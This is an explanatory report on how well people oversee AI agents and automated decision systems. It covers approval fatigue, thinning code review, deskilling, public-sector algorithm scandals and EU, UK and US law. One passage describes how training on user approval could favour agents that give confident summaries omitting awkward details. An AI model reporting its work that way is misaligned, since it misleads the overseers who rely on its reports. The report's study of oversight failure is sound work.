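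### Surrender, or a better way to supervise?

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

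The company attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Wood and Rebera's terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This could well be an improvement, since one well-timed correction may do more good than many approvals given without thought.

The study of 400,000 sessions gives this view some support. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Those who knew most about the task also delegated most, with each instruction from an expert setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expert sessions also reached a success that Anthropic could verify, for example from passing tests, about twice as often as novice ones. If delegation were mainly a sign of giving up, one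 would expect the people who understood least to delegate most. (Claude itself rated the users' expertise and success from transcripts, so these figures are rough.)

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer oversight than it seems. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who approve everything in advance have to interrupt it, so interruptions should become more common as people switch to approving in advance, even if they are no more watchful. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 32% of cases people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to carry on alone. People who dislike working with the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so those who do are a self-selected group.

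People can also stay busy overseeing an agent without paying attention to what it is doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants described prompting the AI, approving its actions and asking it to fix problems while checking only whether the final result worked.

Researchers could help settle the question by planting a command in the sessions of experienced users who had turned on automatic approval, and counting how many interrupted the agent before it ran the command. Until someone does this, the figures show at most that people keep control of the goal and give up control of the method. How much that matters depends on how often mistakes are permanent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a week would take about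 eight that nobody could undo, so a reviewer would have to stop any mistakes among them beforehand.

### Twice the output, and less reading

Finished code is easier to supervise than actions in progress, because reviewers can come back to it later. Developers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

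The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. Total changes tripled but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes that had | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
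| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

None of this did visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps many of the human reviews had never caught much. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and failures, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Developers reverse a change only when somebody notices it is bad, and fewer people were now checking the changes. The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may not see the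 same gains.

Output hardly changed when the company announced its target, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Pressure still played a part, since most developers took up Claude Code in the wave of adoption after the announcement. Some employers have gone further than setting a target. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. The company in the study rewarded output but set no matching target for review, and late in the study period it began to approve some changes automatically.

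Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes may also have involved AI that left no trace.

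Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient towards AI agents as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. With experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes were also not getting smaller. The researchers conclude that people were approving by reflex under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of change an agent gets right, and approval rates alone can't rule this out.

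More automation does not necessarily make reviewers' work easier. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. StrongDM, a software company, has stopped trying to keep up and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

That rule is less reckless than it sounds if the reviews were catching very little. In the second section's example, a reviewer who caught half of a machine's errors saved the firm $50 per decision. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would save $13.60. If each review cost $20, the firm would do better without it. So when reviewers tire, a firm has a reason to drop human review even if the machine does not improve.

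### Losing the skill to take over

Dropping human review is harder to reverse if people then forget how to do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained how this could happen to chemical plant operators and pilots. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

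Operators need to know what a plant is doing at the moment, as well as how it works in general. Those who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone called suddenly to an automated plant has no time to do so. Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, because after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Bainbridge added that keeping a log doesn't solve it either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

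Bainbridge's most serious objection was that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The testers in Anthropic's study had a similar task, although the dangerous command in their test was meant to be recognisable.

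Bainbridge also saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would lack it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She attributed this to skill, which gives people status and the confidence that they can take over. Such reluctance to leave the machine in control has little to do with whether anyone can explain it.

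### What happened to the doctors

The best-known test of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but only in some examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

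The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, about three points more than they found without it in the same period. Before the AI arrived, the same doctors had found them in 28.4%, though the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less effective. If so, part of the performance gap between doctors with and without AI came from dependence on it.

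The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed in age and sex. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the remaining differences between the patients a major concern. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

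A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
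|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. However, the less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and several did only a few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no clear benefit from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

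The two studies may both be right. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once the AI is removed. A lapse in attention would fit this better than a lost skill, and three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to find a growth. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths for them.

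*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. There is even less evidence about Bainbridge's later generation, and it goes against her. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but it studied only six people. Software may be different, because an agent does the work itself instead of pointing out something for the user to examine. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another kept using the tools for fear of falling behind people who used them. If both are typical, people start using agents under pressure to keep up and find it hard to stop once they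 depend on them.

### Can anything keep the supervisor alert?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that the act of supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. Many laws and company policies rely on a human overseer. But users have to check a long stream of the agent's actions and explanations while pursuing their own goals, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

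The paper also describes how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. Tired users tend to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training could favour agents that give confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Those summaries would make tired users even more likely to approve. The prediction is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened.

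Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen remedies but test none of them, and they call for others to do so. Results from other work are relevant to a few of the remedies.

One proposal is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, for example by letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgement when a decision is big enough to be worth their time and they can understand it. Another proposal is to let software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. This has the strongest support, from Anthropic's experiment and, for some properties of code, from machine-checked proofs, but it reduces the human's part in supervision without making the human better at it.

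Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks should help with fatigue. The share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which suggests that even a break that completely restored their attention would leave them missing 83%.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's study shows that planted errors can reveal inattention, but does not show that they cure it. Bainbridge considered a similar idea, making the computer fail more often on purpose, and thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. An employer could avoid this by telling staff that some errors are planted and pointing them out afterwards. Staff might still resent the test as surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

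To preserve skill, they want people to do the task regularly without AI. Bainbridge proposed the same in 1983, suggesting a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if managers found that laughable. The Norwegian doctors kept up their detection rates when they went back to working without AI, so using AI for a while does not necessarily destroy the skill. But the trial did not test whether regular practice protects it.

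The remaining remedies concern incentives. The person who approves the work should not gain from its approval, and employers should drop targets that reward sheer output. The company that He and colleagues studied had done the opposite, and its output doubled with no rise in reversed changes. Its managers would need to see some harm from thinner review before they gave that up. Users may resist too. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

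Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and keeps going. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents improve. The experienced users who interrupt more often may be a sign of adaptation, but the agents they learned on are already out of date.

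Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But because automatic review is now the default, these people get less practice at reviewing.

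## What has made courts and governments refuse or withdraw opaque decisions?

People whose government demands money from them based on computer evidence can't opt out the way a programmer tired of supervising an agent can. But in four well-known cases, lawsuits or public protest forced the authorities to back down.

### Four reversals

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them cover the difference if Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till. Some of these shortfalls existed only in Horizon's records. In one branch in 2015, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. Each further press of the Enter key recorded another £8,000, and Horizon ended up showing a £24,000 shortfall.

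The Post Office pursued branch managers over such losses from about 2000 to 2013, and courts convicted about 1,000 of them, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Branch managers could hardly produce that evidence, because Fujitsu kept the records of known faults. Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that senior employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon could make errors, according to The Post Office Project. Some staff also knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010, The Independent reports.

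In December 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Most of the convictions stood until 2024, when a television drama about the case caused a public outcry and Parliament passed a law to quash them. The BBC reported that more than 3,000 compensation claims were still unresolved in July 2025.

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a single faulty calculation. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only yearly income. From 2015 the government's computers divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the income that people on benefits had reported. Suppose someone had no work for half the year and claimed benefits, then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so it looked as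 if they had hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Unless they could find old payslips to prove otherwise, they received a demand for repayment.

Over about four years the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

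The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, flagged people for fraud investigators. It had a legal basis from 2014 and could link 17 kinds of official data, including records of work, tax, housing and debt. The authorities used it in a handful of mostly poor neighbourhoods. They would not reveal what made someone a risk, because they thought fraudsters would adapt. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended SyRI, ruling that it breached the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The judges did not need to find that it had wrongly accused anyone, and they accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud.

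England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used its grading model only in summer 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed grades and ranked their pupils in each subject. The model took each school's grades from recent years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned them to pupils in rank order. If one history pupil in 20 at a school usually failed, the pupil ranked last was likely to fail too, however good their work was. On 13 August, 39% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets. On 17 August, the government let everyone have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

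### Were any of them better than people?

| System | Had anyone shown that it did better than people? | Why outsiders could not follow it | What happened to the task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | No | Fujitsu and the Post Office did not disclose known faults | Branches were still using a later version in 2025 |
| Robodebt | No | The government did not explain a simple sum | Employers' payroll records now supply earnings for each pay period |
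| SyRI | No | The government kept the risk model secret | A 2024 law lets agencies pool data to look for fraud and other crime |
| Exam grades | Only on the overall spread of grades | Ofqual published its method only on results day | Teachers set grades in 2021, and exams returned in 2022 |

The first three systems had never outperformed people, so their failure is not evidence against the claim. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud. Robodebt was worse than the practice it replaced, in which officials usually checked an averaged figure before claiming a debt.

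The exam model is a harder case. In 2019, about 25% of A-level entries received one of the top two grades. The model awarded them to about 28%, and the switch to teachers' grades raised this to about 38%. The model did much better than the teachers at keeping grades comparable with earlier years, but the public still rejected it. Nobody could tell which method was fairer to individual pupils, because the exams that would have settled the question never took place. Pupils objected that their grades depended on how others at their school had done. This fits the finding, in one of the meta-analyses described earlier, that people resist even a capable machine when they want someone to consider their particular case.

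Opacity mattered less in these cases than it might seem, and was central to the judgment only for SyRI. Anyone could do the Robodebt calculation by hand, and Ofqual published 319 pages about its model without calming the protests. None of the four is known to have been a system that its own makers could not understand. Where outsiders could not see how a system worked, someone had chosen to withhold that information.

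Governments also went back to computers for most of this work. Australia corrected the fault in Robodebt by collecting better data, and kept automated checks on income. In the Netherlands, critics nicknamed the 2024 law "Super SyRI". Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model whose workings its staff could inspect, but dropped it in 2023 after a live trial in which it was biased and no better than case workers at choosing which applications to investigate.

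### Europe's limits on automated decisions

Legislation is a better test of the claim than a scandal over a bad system, because a law can restrict a decision however good the machine is. Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

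The article makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human look at it. These conditions apply however accurate the firm's program is.

The word "solely" weakens this protection. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), most AI systems in use probably fall outside the article because a person has some part in the decision. European regulators' guidance does not accept a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them, but an applicant cannot easily find out what the reviewer did.

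In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made one way of avoiding the article harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was denied a loan because of her score asked how the agency had calculated it, and SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighed the facts about her. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might learn nothing from either of them, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency could say it had only supplied a number.

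In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interest against the firm's.

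The judges suggested that a firm might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. It can do this without understanding its own model. Suppose the program rejects a customer with an income of €2,000 a month. The firm can rerun it with higher incomes until it accepts one, say €2,300. The firm can then truthfully tell the customer that another €300 a month would have been enough, even if nobody knows why the program draws the line there. The ruling ends much secrecy, but it doesn't clearly rule out systems that their own makers don't understand. A model with hundreds of inputs would also allow many such explanations, and the firm could choose the one least embarrassing to it.

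The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 86). High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human had the final say.

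Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require anyone to be able to follow how the system reached a particular output.

### Reasons for refusing credit in America

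In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant, such as a short credit history, and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this to opaque models, saying that lenders could not refuse credit using technology too complex for them to identify the specific reasons. The following year it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it was not the real one. The bureau's position was stricter than the European rulings because it treated a lender's inability to explain its own model as grounds for not using it. Lenders can use other software to estimate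 which facts lowered an applicant's score the most, but the applicant may still not know why those facts counted against them.

### Looser rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Firms no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An employer could, for example, use software alone to reject job applicants, as long as it told them and let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The government wanted to make automation easier for business and public services, and predicted that the Act as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

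This moves the protection from before the decision to after it, and the applicant has to invoke it. Australians who received Robodebt demands could contest them too, but many couldn't find payslips from years earlier or assumed the government must be right.

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission published a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the rules on data and AI. At present, a firm that relies on the contract exception may have to show why a human could not have taken the decision. The amendments would let it automate a decision necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). They would also replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. EDRi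 (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would turn a ban with exceptions into conditional permission.

National governments have hesitated over the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council, which represents those governments, because it left Article 22 unchanged. The draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought the amendment back in a milder form. It restored the language of a right, but its explanatory notes still allowed a firm to automate a decision that a human could also take, citing "greater legal certainty".

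The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The European Parliament must settle its own position before the two can negotiate. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that its members presented a first draft report in July. Until the Council and Parliament agree, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

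The AI part of the package passed faster. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that firms needed to comply were not ready. The Commission's proposal did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were among those postponed, so it is unclear how useful the right will be until those rules apply.

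In the United States, lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because the duty is set by statute and Regulation B. Guidance on how to apply it is easier to withdraw. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects in a single notice, and said it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. In November 2025 it proposed to stop treating a lending policy as discriminatory merely because it has worse effects on one group. Under that proposal, lenders would still have to give rejected applicants reasons, but it would be harder to challenge an opaque model by pointing to its results.

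These changes partly support the claim, because legal resistance to automated decisions is weakening in several places at once. But legislators mostly justified them by cost, growth and legal certainty. They did not wait for proof that machines decide better than people, and the new rules apply however well a machine decides. Legislators therefore seem to have acted under pressure, not because they preferred machine decisions. The changes are also modest so far. Britain still lets people ask for a human to intervene, and no EU institution has proposed abolishing that right.

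### A promise of human control

Less than ten months after Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out his four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines.

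Burnham was worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work for much more capable systems.

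The call is compatible with the new British law, which covers decisions about individual people. A country could let software reject job applicants and still insist that people be able to switch off the most powerful models. Burnham's first guardrail also requires people to be able to notice a failure and intervene, which takes less than understanding each decision, so a government could meet it while its officials followed opaque advice every day.

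The compact is still only a proposal, and the G20 includes the United States. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Does a human overseer make a system safe?

Many of these laws and promises assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight and found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. People tend to accept the machine's mistakes and overrule its correct decisions.

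Green also argued that such policies can do harm. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he warned that they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". An agency may win approval for a flawed system by promising that a human will make the final decision, and then blame that human when something goes wrong.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores if the scores did not determine the sentence and the report containing them carried written warnings about the program's limits. The court relied on judges to correct for a formula that they could not inspect either.

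Human review did not prevent the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters. Prosecutors, judges and juries examined the evidence from Horizon, with lawyers on both sides. Few people who oversee an automated system will have as much time for each decision.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but lost accuracy where the AI was more accurate. If that holds outside the laboratory, a law that requires a human reviewer could make decisions less accurate where machines are better than people.

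Green wanted an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that evidence. Green did not conclude that governments should drop human oversight and let the machines decide.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of his criticism. They acknowledge that oversight fails easily, and that bad design can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. But they think better design can make oversight work. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem, enough control to act on it, training, time and a clearly assigned task. They see approval fatigue as a fault in how an organisation has arranged the work.

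They also divide the job among several people. In their example, an AI program looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior colleague audits past decisions, a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the program's accuracy, and a compliance officer can order changes. An auditor who doesn't understand how the program reads any one scan can still discover, by checking a thousand past results, that it misses too many bleeds. This answers part of Green's objection, which is strongest when one official has to judge each output as it appears. But the paper only offers a framework and a template, and doesn't test whether hospitals that use them catch more errors.

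The flaw in Australia's debt scheme was understood while the scheme was still running. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme, but the government did not appeal and kept sending demands for more than two years.

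## Is there good reason to refuse a better judge that cannot give reasons?

Australians who received Robodebt demands needed to know how the government had calculated their debts, because the calculation was wrong. Even if 99% of the 433,000 recipients had owed the money, about 4,300 would have received a false demand, and the rest might still have wanted to know why they had to pay.

People may want an explanation as a sign that a decision is accurate, much as a buyer asks to see a used car's service history. If that is all they want, proof that a machine is more accurate than any person should satisfy them, and their reluctance should fade as the claim predicts. But they may also want an explanation so that they can plan their lives, correct a mistake or check how officials use their power. Greater accuracy doesn't help them do those things, so they could have good reason to refuse a machine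 that outperformed everyone.

People may have a good reason to refuse and still not refuse. But a refusal is easier to defend in a court or parliament if it doesn't rest on a mistake about how accurate the machine is, so it is more likely to last.

### Results without reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should put accuracy before explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts that London, like Zittrain, compared opaque machines with drugs such as lithium, which work for unknown reasons. He called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy.

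Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. For many years, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

However, an accurate prediction can be dangerous if people don't know why it is accurate. Researchers found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have killed some of them. A defender of opaque systems can fairly reply that the hospital should have tested the network on that decision before using it. But someone has to suspect such a problem before they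 can design a test for it, and an interpretable model makes the problem easier to notice.

Hatherley and colleagues answer London on his own terms. They argue that patients benefit from an accurate program only if doctors respond to it sensibly, so a less accurate program that doctors understand could save more lives. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites experiments in which people made poor use of accurate AI. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI, and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those with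 one that was 75% accurate.

These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that most tests of AI explanations have found little or no improvement in people's decisions. He blames the quality of current explanations, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results, nobody can object to it on those grounds. So if a trial showed that REDMOD saved lives in ordinary hospitals, this part of his case would no longer apply to it.

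Hatherley and colleagues also argue that designers should build interpretable systems because doctors may refuse to use uninterpretable ones, even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. That is sensible advice for a company selling software today. But it assumes that doctors are reluctant, so it would lose its force if their reluctance faded.

### Are human judges any easier to understand?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge may believe that a defendant's record determined the sentence when irritation with the defendant's manner influenced it more. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues,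 who think people object to opaque algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this defence of machines. The defence is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so nobody should ask for it to be more transparent. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion is doubtful, because one could equally ask both judges and machines to be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

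A judge's written reasons can also be useful even when they don't describe what went on in the judge's head. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is good. If a judge justifies a long sentence by citing three earlier burglaries, the defendant can prove that someone else committed two of them. An appeal court can then reduce the sentence without knowing what the judge was thinking.

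A risk score like the one from COMPAS gives the defendant no justification to dispute. But an AI model that writes in ordinary language could provide one, as a judge does, and a lawyer could challenge it in the same way. If people need only a justification, they might accept decisions from a machine that nobody understands, provided that the decisions came with written reasons and a court could overturn them.

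### When to accept the machine's view

Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the machine will be right on 19 of those. A doctor who always follows the machine will be right 95% of the time. A doctor who follows it in only half of the disagreements, chosen at random, will be right 87.5% of the time.

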